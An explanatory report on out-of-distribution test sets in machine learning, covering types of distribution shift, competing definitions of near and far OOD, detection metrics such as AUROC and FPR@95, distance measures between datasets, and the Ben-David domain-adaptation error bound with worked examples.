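# Near and far out-of-distribution test sets: how they are built and what results on one say about the other

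## What is an out-of-distribution test set?

A machine-learning model learns from a set of examples called the training set, and its developers then evaluate it on a test set of examples that were not used in training. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test set is one whose examples differ systematically from those in the training set. For example, if a classifier (a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes) has learned to tell cats from dogs in photographs, an OOD test set might contain cartoons of cats and dogs, or photographs of airplanes. Researchers build these sets because the data a model receives in use is rarely exactly like the data its developers collected. They call some sets near and others far, depending on how much the inputs differ from the training data, and have done a good deal of work on whether results at one distance predict results at another.

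Most test sets are in-distribution (ID), which means they come from the same source as the training data. Researchers usually build them by collecting one body of data, shuffling it and holding part of it back. Shuffling makes both parts samples from the same source, so the model's error on the held-out part is a fair estimate of its error on any further data from that source. This estimate can be precise. If a classifier's true accuracy is 90%, its accuracy on 1,000 held-out images will usually be within two percentage points of that.

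The precision does not carry over to data from other sources. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a section of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes a company that wanted a roadside detector for self-driving cars. Labelled road images were expensive, so the company added synthetic ones from a game engine. The detector did very well on test images from the same engine but failed badly in a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with one simple texture and the detector had learned to recognize that texture. Researchers call this a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. No held-out set from the engine could have exposed the problem, since its roadsides had the same texture.

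The textbook also describes a more extreme case, in which the inputs stay the same but every label flips, so that all cats now count as dogs. Nothing in the images would reveal the change. Without some assumption about how the new data relate to the old, good accuracy on one implies nothing about accuracy on the other. People therefore classify shifts by what they assume stays fixed.

### Four ways for the data to change

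Let x be an input and y its correct label. The training set is drawn from a distribution P(x, y), which describes how often each pair of input and label occurs, and the test set is drawn from a distribution Q(x, y). A test set is out-of-distribution (OOD) when Q ≠ P, unlike an ordinary held-out set, for which Q = P.

Either distribution can be factored in two ways, which *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) uses to classify types of shift. The factorization P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) describes drawing an input and then its label, while P(x, y) = P(y) P(x | y) describes drawing a class and then an example of it.

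In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs differs between training and testing (P(x) ≠ Q(x)), but the correct label for each input stays the same (P(y | x) = Q(y | x)). Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and tested on cartoons of them. If Q only changes how often familiar inputs appear, a developer can compensate by weighting each training example by Q(x)/P(x). This does not work for cartoons, because P(x) is zero for a cartoon and the weight would be infinite. The claim that P(y | x) has stayed the same also depends on people agreeing that a drawn cat is still a cat.

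In label shift, the frequency of the classes changes, P(y) ≠ Q(y), but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, P(x | y) = Q(x | y). For example, if a disease becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same, a model trained before the change to diagnose from symptoms will underestimate how likely the disease is.

Concept shift changes how inputs are labelled, so P(y | x) ≠ Q(y | x). For example, the same fizzy drink is called "soda" in one part of the United States and "pop" in another, so a model trained on labels from one region will mislabel the drink in the other.

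Under semantic shift, the test set contains classes that the training set lacked, so Q(y) > 0 for some y with P(y) = 0. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a cat-dog classifier shown an airplane. The classifier cannot be right, because "airplane" is not one of its labels.

The literature does not use these names consistently, so a reader comparing papers has to go by the formulas. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) uses "semantic (label) shift" for the arrival of new classes, which combines two things that this report separates. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines semantic shift as a change in the relationship between input and target, which is closer to concept shift as defined above.

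Real data also mix these kinds of shift. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats semantic and covariate shift as independent axes, so a test set can have either or both. For the cat-dog classifier, a cartoon of an airplane would have both. Covariate and label shift can also occur one after the other, and *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) works out the family of distributions that such sequences produce.

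Telling the kinds of shift apart after the fact can be impossible. Suppose a clinic's patients cough more this month than last. More of them may have flu, which would be label shift, or the clinic may have started to admit more people with coughs of every sort, which would be covariate shift. Without the diagnoses, the count of coughs is consistent with either explanation. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) makes the same point generally: under its assumptions, data alone cannot separate the two. Someone who builds a test set on purpose is better placed to tell, because they made the change themselves by redrawing the photographs or holding back the class.

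Q ≠ P is a weak definition because it includes very small differences. Photographs taken on a Tuesday differ slightly in distribution from those taken on the Monday, but few people would call them OOD. In *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal criticise the "difference in distribution" definition because it can lead people to mistake progress on one narrow type of shift for progress on OOD data in general. They propose four narrower types and a template researchers can use to state which shift they mean.

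### Answering and flagging

An OOD test set can serve two tasks that call for opposite behaviour. In OOD generalisation, the task has not changed and the model should still answer correctly, for example by labelling a cartoon cat as a cat. In OOD detection, the model should withhold its answer and flag the input, usually because none of its classes fits. Yang and colleagues associate covariate shift mainly with generalisation and semantic shift with detection. They also define detection more broadly, to include any input that a model cannot generalise to or that its makers would prefer it not try to generalise to.

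The broader definition matters in fields like medicine. A hospital may prefer a classifier that rejects scans from an unfamiliar machine, even though the disease is the same and the classifier might well be right. The people who set the test therefore have to decide how the model should handle each kind of shift. When they do not, the aim of detecting shifted data conflicts with the aim of generalising to it. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) describes detectors so sensitive to style that they reject familiar classes in a new style, which are the same inputs that researchers working on generalisation want models to accept.

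The two tasks also need different test data. A generalisation set needs inputs with correct labels drawn from the training classes. A detection set needs both ID and OOD inputs and a record of which is which, and its builders must remove any OOD image that shows one of the training classes.

Research on OOD detection and research on OOD generalisation use "near" and "far" differently, and definitions also vary within each field. In detection, the terms usually describe how much the new classes resemble the old ones. For a cat-dog classifier, a fox would be near and an airplane far. In generalisation, they describe how much the inputs have changed while the task stays the same, so a slightly blurred photograph of a cat is near and a rough line drawing of one is far. A fox and a blurred cat can therefore both be called near OOD, even though the classifier has a correct label only for the cat.

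### The scores

The basic measure of generalisation is accuracy, the share of inputs that the model labels correctly. The accuracy gap is ID accuracy minus OOD accuracy. A classifier that gets 92% of held-out photographs and 75% of cartoons right has a gap of 17 points. The gap means little without both accuracies. A model that gets 60% of photographs and 58% of cartoons right has a gap of only 2 points, but it is much less accurate on cartoons than the first model. A gap can also have causes other than unfamiliarity. If the cartoons are crude, for example, people may find them harder too.

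Detection needs a different measure because the detector has to separate in-distribution inputs from out-of-distribution ones. A detector scores how unusual each input looks and flags those that score above a threshold. One simple method treats a low value of a classifier's highest class probability as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. Li and colleagues object that this measures doubt between the known classes, not whether the input comes from a different distribution. The classifier may give an airplane a high probability of being a dog if the airplane shares the features that separate dogs from cats.

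Any threshold trades missed OOD inputs against false alarms, so researchers often report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes. The AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random OOD input as more unusual than a random ID input. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

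Five inputs are enough to work one out by hand. Let three ID inputs have unusualness scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and let two OOD inputs have scores of 0.5 and 0.9. There are 3 × 2 = 6 ways to pair an ID input with an OOD input. The OOD input at 0.9 outscores all three ID inputs, which makes three pairs in the right order. The OOD input at 0.5 outscores 0.1 and 0.3 but not 0.6, which makes two more. Five pairs out of six are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%. (A tie would count as half a pair.)

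The false-positive rate at 95% true positives, or FPR@95, measures performance at a single threshold instead. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a suite of benchmarks for detectors, counts ID inputs as the positives. The threshold is set so that the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs, and the FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs that it also accepts. Lower is better. With only three ID inputs in the example, reaching 95% means accepting all three, so the threshold has to be just above 0.6. The detector then accepts the OOD input at 0.5 and rejects the one at 0.9, which gives an FPR@95 of 50%, even though the same scores produced a respectable AUROC.

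The false-positive rate depends on which inputs count as positives. If the OOD inputs do, the detector in the example has to flag both of them, which means also flagging the ID input with a score of 0.6, and the false-positive rate becomes one in three. The AUROC is 83% either way.

Neither measure accounts for how rare OOD inputs are in practice. Suppose 100 inputs out of 10,000 are OOD, and the threshold accepts 95% of the ID inputs. The detector then wrongly flags 495 of the other 9,900. Even if it catches every OOD input, about five alarms in six are false. A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee that the detector catches wrong answers, since a classifier can mislabel an ordinary dog and correctly label a strange one. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* argues on these grounds that safety monitors should instead be tested on how well they discard incorrect predictions.

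### Which training distribution?

All of these definitions refer to P, so using them requires knowing what P is. This is fairly easy for a classifier trained on one dataset. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Anyone can inspect the training images, and a photograph of a house number plainly belongs to none of the ten classes.

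Foundation models are large models trained in stages. They first learn from a very broad mixture of data, much of it from the web, which is called pretraining. Their developers then adapt them with smaller, more selective datasets. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a separate reference distribution for each stage: pretraining, training on examples of instructions and good responses, later training on human preferences, and any fine-tuning for a particular job. An input can therefore be OOD for one stage but not another. If a company fine-tunes a language model on English customer emails, a French email is outside the fine-tuning distribution but almost certainly inside the pretraining distribution. Outsiders often cannot see the pretraining data of proprietary models.

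Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *Contextures* (2025) argues that pretraining sets are now so large that a test sample is very unlikely to be missing from them, so it is enough to study subpopulation shift, in which familiar kinds of data appear in new proportions. That seems too strong. Some test sets may really be new, and even when the inputs are familiar, the correct answers can change, which is called concept shift. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, give the example of asking a model trained before 2023 which team the footballer Lionel Messi plays for. The model may favour Paris Saint-Germain over Inter Miami even if the question appeared in its pretraining data a thousand times, because the answer has since changed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also warns that a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles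 its pretraining data and still fail when the goal or the form of the interaction changes.

Researchers can create a clear example of an out-of-distribution test set by training a small model themselves. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trains a model from scratch, one character at a time, on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories that GPT-4 wrote and that should contain no typos. The model has therefore seen essentially no misspelled words. The experimenters then put a single typo, which leaves the word's length unchanged, into each of a chosen percentage of the words, and that percentage sets the size of the shift. People who test a commercial language model from outside don't have this control. They can measure how far a test set lies from a fine-tuning set that they hold, but they mostly have to guess its distance from the pretraining data.

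## What makes a shift near or far?

Researchers have defined near and far in at least five ways, and a test set that is near under one definition can be far under another. Fixed cases make the differences easier to see. Suppose the training set is CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Four test sets will serve for comparison:

- CIFAR-100, which has similar small photographs in 100 other classes, such as leopard, oak tree and orange
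- Street View House Numbers (SVHN), which has photographs of digits on buildings
- Textures, which has pictures of patterned surfaces
- corrupted CIFAR-10, which has the ordinary CIFAR-10 test photographs with noise, blur or artificial weather added

### Early use of the terms

The terms "near" and "far" come from work on OOD detection. Winkens and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 and measured how well it detected each CIFAR-100 class as an outlier. They sorted the CIFAR-100 classes by their similarity to the training classes and used "near OOD" for the most similar end of the scale. They note that a leopard resembles CIFAR-10 classes such as cat and dog, while an oak tree or an orange resembles none of the CIFAR-10 classes. Near and far were regions of a continuous scale, and CIFAR-100 had classes in both.

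Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, applied "near" and "far" to whole datasets. They credited Winkens and colleagues with distinguishing near tasks, which are harder, from far tasks. For a model trained on CIFAR-100, they called SVHN far and CIFAR-10 near, because CIFAR-10's classes resemble those of CIFAR-100. The best detectors at the time had an AUROC close to 99% on SVHN and about 85% on CIFAR-10.

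This usage combined two ideas, how much the classes resemble each other and how badly detectors do. The same paper's experiments show that detectors can do well even when the classes are similar, as leopards and cats are. Fort and colleagues took a Vision Transformer, a type of image network, that had already learned from a much larger collection of labelled images, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-100. The AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 images rose from 85% to 96%, which matched their rough estimate of human performance from trying the task themselves. When they swapped the datasets and trained on CIFAR-10, the same kind of network detected CIFAR-100 images with an AUROC of 98.5%, which is within the range they reported for far sets, about 98% or higher.

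Difficulty also depends on which of the two datasets is used for training. With BiT, a network of an older design, the AUROC was 82% when CIFAR-100 was the training set and CIFAR-10 supplied the outliers, but 96% when the datasets were swapped.

In *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues objected that people were using "near" and "far" as labels for difficulty. They argued that the terms were not well defined without a model-independent measure of nearness.

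### Five definitions

In the first version of OpenOOD (2022), Yang and colleagues separated near from far test sets by the kind of change. Near and far sets both contain new classes, but near sets look like the training data, while far sets have an obviously different style. For CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 is therefore near, and textures and street-view digits are far. Corrupted CIFAR-10 is neither, because its classes are not new. This rule ignores how different the new classes are. For example, Yang and colleagues count FashionMNIST, which has pictures of clothing, as near to MNIST's handwritten digits because the backgrounds are similar.

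Researchers do not all use "near" and "far" for the same kinds of shift. *FlowCon* (2024), which proposes a detector, uses nearly the opposite scheme, with only semantic shift in its far tests and both semantic and covariate shift in its near tests.

Mukhoti and colleagues distinguish perceptual similarity, which is how alike two images look, from semantic similarity, which is how alike the things in them are. They call images "shifted" if they look different from the training data but show familiar classes, "near" if they look familiar but show new classes, and "far" if they look different and show new classes. Corrupted CIFAR-10 is therefore shifted, CIFAR-100 is near, and the digits and textures are far.

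To generate test images of each kind, they turned both similarities into numbers. For perceptual similarity, they compare the activations that two images produce in a pretrained network. For semantic similarity, they run an image through several classifiers and compute

H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction),

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. If every classifier confidently predicts "dog", both terms are small and so is the difference. If one confidently predicts "dog" and another "ship", each prediction has low entropy but their average has high entropy, so the difference is large. Mukhoti and colleagues take a large difference as a sign of a new class. The score still depends on which classifiers they trained, so it isn't quite the model-independent measure whose absence they criticised.

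A third approach uses a hierarchy of classes. Kim, Koo and Hwang (2021), in *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks*, call a class near if it shares a superclass (a broader category) with at least one training class, and far if it comes from a completely different source. For a classifier of lions and tigers, a leopard is near and a car is far. Digits are far when the training classes are CIFAR's objects.

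Under this definition, CIFAR-100 has no single distance from CIFAR-10. Leopard is near, because leopards and cats are both mammals. Oak tree shares no such category with the ten training classes, but it doesn't come from a completely different source either. The label also depends on how broad a superclass may be, since an oak and a cat are both living things. Kim and colleagues avoid much of this ambiguity in their benchmark by training on 40 of the CIFAR-100 classes, testing on the other 60, and using the superclasses that come with the dataset. *FlowCon* instead labels CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 as mixed near and far, on the grounds that the two datasets share classes.

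*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the second version of the benchmark, uses two rules to sort test sets into near and far. For CIFAR-10 the rule is based on content, so CIFAR-100 is near because it also shows objects, while digits and textures are far. Zhang and colleagues found this too ambiguous for ImageNet, a collection of photographs whose 1,000 classes are very diverse. There they grouped test sets by how well existing detectors did on them, with the hard sets as near and the easy ones as far. If the same rule were applied to CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 would be near for most detectors, but hardly so for the Vision Transformer that Fort and colleagues used. Zhang and colleagues count a blurry photograph of a known class as in-distribution, so corrupted CIFAR-10 would not be an OOD set.

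The last definition uses only the distance between inputs. Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, define the size of a covariate shift as

Δ = d(P(x), Q(x)),

where d is some distance between the training and test distributions of inputs. The shift is near if Δ is small and far if it is large. Among variants of ImageNet, they class two as near: ImageNet-V2, a second set of photographs that its makers collected by the original procedure, and GenImage, which has AI-generated pictures of the same classes. They class ImageNet-R, which has paintings, sketches and other renditions, as far, along with the corrupted version, ImageNet-C, at all five levels of severity. Corrupted CIFAR-10 would presumably be far too. The other three test sets fall outside the definition because their classes are new.

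| Definition | CIFAR-100 | Street-view digits | Textures | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of change | near | far | far | not OOD |
| Two similarities | near | far | far | shifted |
| Class hierarchy | near for some classes, unclear for others | far | far | not OOD |
| Observed difficulty | near for most detectors | far | far | not OOD |
| Input distance | not covered | not covered | not covered | far |

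### Where the definitions disagree

Researchers disagree most about the corrupted photographs. Zhang and colleagues treat them as ordinary test data that a detector should accept, while Gabetni and colleagues treat them as a far shift that it should flag. Neither group is mistaken, because they want detectors for different purposes. But a claim that a method "works on far shifts" could refer to house numbers in one paper and noisy photographs of dogs in another.

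Some test sets have also moved from near to far. For ImageNet, the far group in the first version of OpenOOD contained only textures and two sets of digits. The second version also puts iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs, and OpenImage-O in the far group, because detectors could easily distinguish them from ImageNet.

Averages can hide these differences. *RankOOD* (2025) reports near-OOD results with CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-class subset of ImageNet as training data. For a detector that uses the highest class probability, it reports AUROCs of 88.0%, 80.3% and 83.3%, and an average of 83.9%. OpenOOD v1.5 includes the same three training sets. If *RankOOD* also uses the near groups from OpenOOD v1.5, its average combines two groups that Zhang and colleagues chose by content with one that they chose by difficulty.

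Even with a purely numerical definition, which of two shifts is farther can depend on the layer where distance is measured. Gabetni and colleagues measure the distance between the average representations of two sets of images in a Vision Transformer. In a middle layer, the renditions in ImageNet-R are closer to ImageNet than the mildest corruptions are (0.037 against 0.071), but in the last layer the renditions are farther away (0.344 against 0.215).

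### Is near harder by definition?

The common claim that near shifts are harder to detect than far ones is a finding only if the test sets were grouped by something other than detection difficulty. Suppose detectors have average AUROCs of 70%, 75%, 90%, 92% and 95% on five test sets, and someone calls the lowest two near and the rest far. The near average is then 72.5% and the far average about 92%, but only because that person put the hard sets in the near group.

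The ImageNet split in OpenOOD v1.5 has this problem because Zhang and colleagues used detectors' results to make it. They cite the large margin between their near and far results as evidence that the groups differ in difficulty for all detectors. But for the detectors they used to make the split, the near group was almost certain to be harder on average. It is still informative that individual detectors agree with the average, and a detector invented later might not. Their CIFAR-10 results are better evidence that near is harder, since they chose those groups by content.

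With input distance there is a mathematical reason to expect near shifts to be harder. Gabetni and colleagues use a standard result about a detector that sees equal numbers of ordinary and shifted images. The lowest error rate that any detector can achieve is

½ × (1 − TV),

where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. At a distance of 0.2 even the best possible detector is wrong 40% of the time, and at 0.9 it is wrong 5% of the time.

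Real detectors can fall well short of the best possible one, and their results need not follow this order. Gabetni and colleagues tested several that learn from a set of ordinary images and an unlabelled mixture of ordinary and shifted ones. One of them, Dist-PU, had an AUROC of 84.5% on near shifts of ImageNet and 96.7% on far ones, as expected. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, it did better on the near shift (99.8%) than on the far one (89.5%). However, the table of measured distances covers only ImageNet. For EuroSAT, they seem to have assigned the labels by analogy, with AI-regenerated images as near and simulated atmospheric and sensor faults as far. The reversal might mean that near shifts can be easier to detect, or that the EuroSAT labels are wrong.

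### Adjacent classes

Some new classes are closer to the training data than those in the usual near sets. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, call them adjacent. To make an adjacent test, they hold out a random quarter of the classes in one dataset and train on the rest, so the new classes come from the same source as the old ones. In a dataset of facial expressions, the test images might even show a face from the training set with a different expression.

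They designed the test to expose a failure they call label blindness. Some detectors learn without labels, for example by matching differently altered copies of the same photograph. A network may be able to do this with faces by using the person's features and ignoring the expression. The authors prove that if the expression is statistically independent of everything the training task requires, the most compact representation sufficient for the task contains no information about the expression. A detector that uses this representation cannot detect a new expression.

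In their experiments, one such detector had AUROCs between 52% and 61% on adjacent classes of faces, cars and food, and did little better than guessing on faces and cars. An ordinary classifier trained with labels scored between 69% and 79%. When the outliers were CIFAR images instead, the detector trained without labels scored at least 98%, so the far test alone would not have revealed the problem.

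Adjacent detection has been presented as a new task, but its way of splitting the data is older. The first version of OpenOOD already included tests from the neighbouring field of open-set recognition. In one of them, a model is trained on six CIFAR-10 classes and tested on the other four. Kim and colleagues made a similar near set from CIFAR-100.

Holding out some of a dataset's classes does not guarantee that they will be close to the rest. In CIFAR-10, for example, an airplane does not look much like a dog. The labelled classifier had an adjacent AUROC of 85% on CIFAR-10, give or take six points. This is not clearly lower than the 88% that *RankOOD* reports for the same scoring method on ordinary near sets, although the networks differ.

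How much adjacent classes matter depends on the application. A dataset of diseases cannot include one that first appears next year, and the new disease may look much like the old ones. A dataset of Second World War aircraft doesn't have this problem, because there will be no new types.

### The heap objection

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that even the boundary between ID and OOD is arbitrary. They compare it to the sorites paradox, in which someone removes grains from a heap of sand one at a time and no single removal seems to stop it being a heap. Similarly, no particular amount of difference seems to make an image OOD. For example, "African bush elephant" can be labelled a new class when "African elephant" is already a training class, and a photograph with the new label "athlete" may show a T-shirt, which is also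 a training class. If that boundary is arbitrary, a second one between near and far is at least as hard to defend.

One response is to define the first boundary exactly. Zhang and colleagues consider the joint distribution of inputs and labels, and call a distribution OOD if practically all of its probability lies where the training distribution has almost none. A test set containing only new classes meets this condition, however familiar its images look. But this makes the boundary only as reliable as the labels, which is the problem with the elephants. The definition also cannot separate near from far, because leopards and house numbers both have labels that CIFAR-10 lacks, so neither overlaps with it at all.

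Another response is that vague terms can still be useful. People can agree that leopards are closer to CIFAR-10 than house numbers are without knowing exactly where near ends and far begins. The vagueness does more harm when researchers average results within each group. In the example with five test sets, moving the 90% set from far to near raises the near average from 72.5% to 78.3% and the far average from 92.3% to 93.5%, even though no detector has changed.

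Long and colleagues proposed measuring the degree of shift instead, and built a benchmark with eight levels each of semantic and covariate shift. This is close to the continuous scale that Winkens and colleagues started with. Someone still has to decide which differences to measure, which network to measure them with and where one level ends. Mukhoti and colleagues also had to choose cutoffs when they generated near images. They kept images with disagreement scores between 0.2 and 0.6 for CIFAR-10, but between 0.4 and 0.8 for CIFAR-100. A graded result shows where on the scale a detector starts to fail, so readers who would have drawn the line between near and far somewhere else can still use it.

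## How is distance from the training data measured?

Researchers usually measure distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers that a trained network computes from its inputs. Comparing raw pixels works poorly because two photographs of the same dog can differ in nearly every pixel. Some measures give the distance from one input to the training data, while others compare two whole datasets. Different measures can rank the same two test sets in opposite orders, and a model does not always do worse on the farther one.

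### The main measures

The Mahalanobis distance runs from an input to the average of the training data, in units that account for how the training data spread out. For an embedding x, and training data with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, it is

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

With a single feature, the Mahalanobis distance is the number of standard deviations between an input x and the mean. With several features, it also accounts for correlations between them. Suppose two features each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but their Mahalanobis distances are about 1.0 and 4.5, because the training data rarely have one feature high and the other low. Detectors often compute the distance to each class mean and keep the smallest.

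The nearest-neighbour distance needs no mean or covariance:

dₖ(x) = the distance from x to its k-th closest training example.

When distance is measured to the k nearest neighbours, setting k above 1 keeps a single odd training example from making an unusual input look familiar. This measure helps when the training data form separate clusters. A point halfway between two equal clusters is at the overall mean, so its Mahalanobis distance from that mean is zero, but its nearest neighbours may be far away.

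The Fréchet distance compares two datasets by treating each as a normal distribution. Its square is

F² = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² + Tr(Σ_P + Σ_Q − 2(Σ_P Σ_Q)^½),

where P is the training distribution, Q is the test distribution and Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. For one feature with standard deviations σ_P and σ_Q, the formula shrinks to (μ_P − μ_Q)² + (σ_P − σ_Q)². Two datasets with the same means and covariances have a Fréchet distance of zero, even if their shapes differ in other ways.

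The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares how similar inputs are within each dataset with how similar they are across the two:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)].

Here x and x′ are random training inputs, y and y′ are random test inputs, E is an average, and the kernel k is a formula for similarity that the researcher chooses. If the datasets have the same distribution, the three averages are equal and the MMD is zero. With one feature and the kernel k(x, y) = xy, the MMD is the difference between the two means. A common alternative is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−(x − y)²/2w²), whose width w sets how close two inputs must be to count as similar.

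The proxy A-distance comes from training a classifier to tell the two datasets apart. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, define it from that classifier's error rate ε:

d_A = 2(1 − 2ε).

The distance is 0 if the classifier can only guess, which gives an error ε of 50%, and 2 if it never makes a mistake. Computing the exact A-distance requires finding the best classifier of a given type, which is usually too hard, so researchers train an ordinary one and use its error instead.

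### Two test sets that swap places

These measures can disagree. Suppose the training data has one feature with distribution N(0, 1), a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Test set A has distribution N(1, 1), with the same spread but a mean one unit higher. Test set B has distribution N(0, 9), with the same mean but a standard deviation of 3.

Different measures can disagree about which test set is farther from the training data. Suppose a feature is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the training data, mean 1 and standard deviation 1 in test set A, and mean 0 and standard deviation 3 in test set B. The squared Fréchet distance from the training data is (0 − 1)² + (1 − 1)² = 1 for A and (0 − 0)² + (1 − 3)² = 4 for B, so B is farther. A is farther if distance is measured by the difference in means, which is 1 for A and 0 for B.

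The other measures can go either way:

| Measure | Set A | Set B | Farther set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 1 | 0 | A |
| Squared Fréchet distance | 1 | 4 | B |
| Average squared Mahalanobis distance | 2 | 9 | B |
| Share of values beyond ±3, where training neighbours are scarce | 2.3% | 31.7% | B |
| Squared MMD, Gaussian kernel of width 1 | 0.177 | 0.204 | B |
| Squared MMD, Gaussian kernel of width 10 | 0.0097 | 0.0038 | A |
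| A-distance, classifier with one cut | 0.77 | 0.48 | A |
| A-distance, classifier with up to two cuts | 0.77 | 0.97 | B |

The order in which the MMD ranks sets A and B depends on the width of the kernel. Under a wide kernel, nearly every pair of values counts as similar, and the small differences that remain mostly reflect the means. The ranking by A-distance also depends on the type of classifier. One cut at 0.5 separates set A from the training data fairly well, but a classifier needs two cuts to pick out the unusual values in set B because they lie on both sides of the training data. Readers therefore need to know the kernel width to interpret an MMD and the type of classifier to interpret an A-distance.

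Measures may agree better on real test sets. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) combined four measures to sort image datasets into near, mid and far. They computed embeddings with CLIP, a network trained on captioned images to give an image and its description similar embeddings. Two of the measures, the Fréchet distance and a form of MMD, compare whole datasets. The other two compare each image with the training classes, using the angle between its embedding and the closest class average, and its similarity to the closest class name. A clustering algorithm then grouped test sets with similar scores.

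Leaving out any one measure changed the order of the datasets only slightly (the rank correlation stayed at 0.85 or above). Three versions of CLIP produced similar orders for every measure except the one based on class names, so Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier never use that one alone.

The groups still depend on the training set. The same measures put the street-view digits in the mid group for classifiers trained on the CIFAR datasets, but in the far group for those trained on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The number of groups can also change. The rule that gave three groups for these training sets gave two for ImageNet.

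### A limit on the error

If distance could be turned into a prediction of accuracy, a developer could estimate how a model would do on new data without labelling any of it. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known result of this kind, for classifiers with two classes. Let H be the set of classifiers that a learner can choose from, and let ε_P(h) and ε_Q(h) be the error rates of a classifier h on the training and test distributions. Then

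ε_Q(h) ≤ ε_P(h) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ.

The divergence d(P, Q) measures how much the shift can change the rate at which two classifiers disagree:

d(P, Q) = 2 × max |Pr_P[h(x) ≠ h′(x)] − Pr_Q[h(x) ≠ h′(x)]|,

where the maximum is over all pairs h, h′ in H. (Strictly it is a supremum, since no pair may quite reach it.) The joint error λ is the smallest value of ε_P + ε_Q that any single classifier in H achieves.

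The proof compares h with the classifier h* that achieves λ. When h is wrong on a test input, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. The error of h on the test distribution is therefore at most the error of h* there plus their rate of disagreement. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on the training distribution by at most ½ d(P, Q). On the training distribution, the two can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement is at most the sum of their errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound, since the errors of h* on the two distributions add up to λ.

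The joint error, λ, accounts for concept shift. If every cat and dog label flips, the divergence is zero because the inputs are unchanged. But any classifier's error rates before and after the flip add up to 1, so λ is 1 and the bound allows an error rate of 100% after the flip.

Sets A and B show how loose the bound can be. Suppose the correct label is "positive" for values above 0, but a model puts the cut at 0.1. It is wrong only on values between 0 and 0.1, which make up 4.0% of the training distribution, 2.5% of A and 1.3% of B. Let H contain every classifier with one cut. The joint error is zero, because a cut at 0 is right everywhere. Half the divergence is 0.38 for A and 0.48 for B, so the bound allows errors of up to 42% on A and 52% on B. The actual error is lower on both sets than on the training distribution, and it is lowest on B.

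The bound is so high because it has to hold for the worst pair of classifiers in H. For B, that pair has cuts at about −1.57 and 1.57, and the two classifiers disagree on 88% of the training distribution but only 40% of B. Classifiers with cuts at 0 and 0.1 disagree on very little of either distribution, but the formula does not use this.

The same problem occurs with real data. In their earlier paper, Ben-David and colleagues studied a program that labels words by part of speech, trained on Wall Street Journal articles and tested on biomedical abstracts. With the original features, the proxy A-distance was 1.796 out of a maximum of 2. Half of that is already about 0.90, but the program mislabelled only 25.3% of the biomedical words. The comparison is rough because the program chooses among many parts of speech, while the theory covers two classes.

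They also tried two ways of compressing the features. A random projection gave a distance of 0.223 and an error of 56.1%. Structural correspondence learning, which describes words by how often they occur near words common to both kinds of text, gave almost the same distance, 0.211, but an error of only 21.6%. The random projection had discarded information the program needed, and its training loss was much higher. This is consistent with the bound, which includes the training error, but distance alone was not enough to distinguish the two methods.

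Estimating the terms adds further slack. When Ben-David and colleagues replace the true divergence with an estimate from m unlabelled examples of each kind, they have to add

4√((2v log(2m) + log(2/δ))/m),

where v is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the classifiers are, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. For a linear classifier with 99 features, v is 100. With 10,000 examples and δ = 5%, the extra term is about 1.8, although no error rate can exceed 1. Large neural networks are far more flexible.

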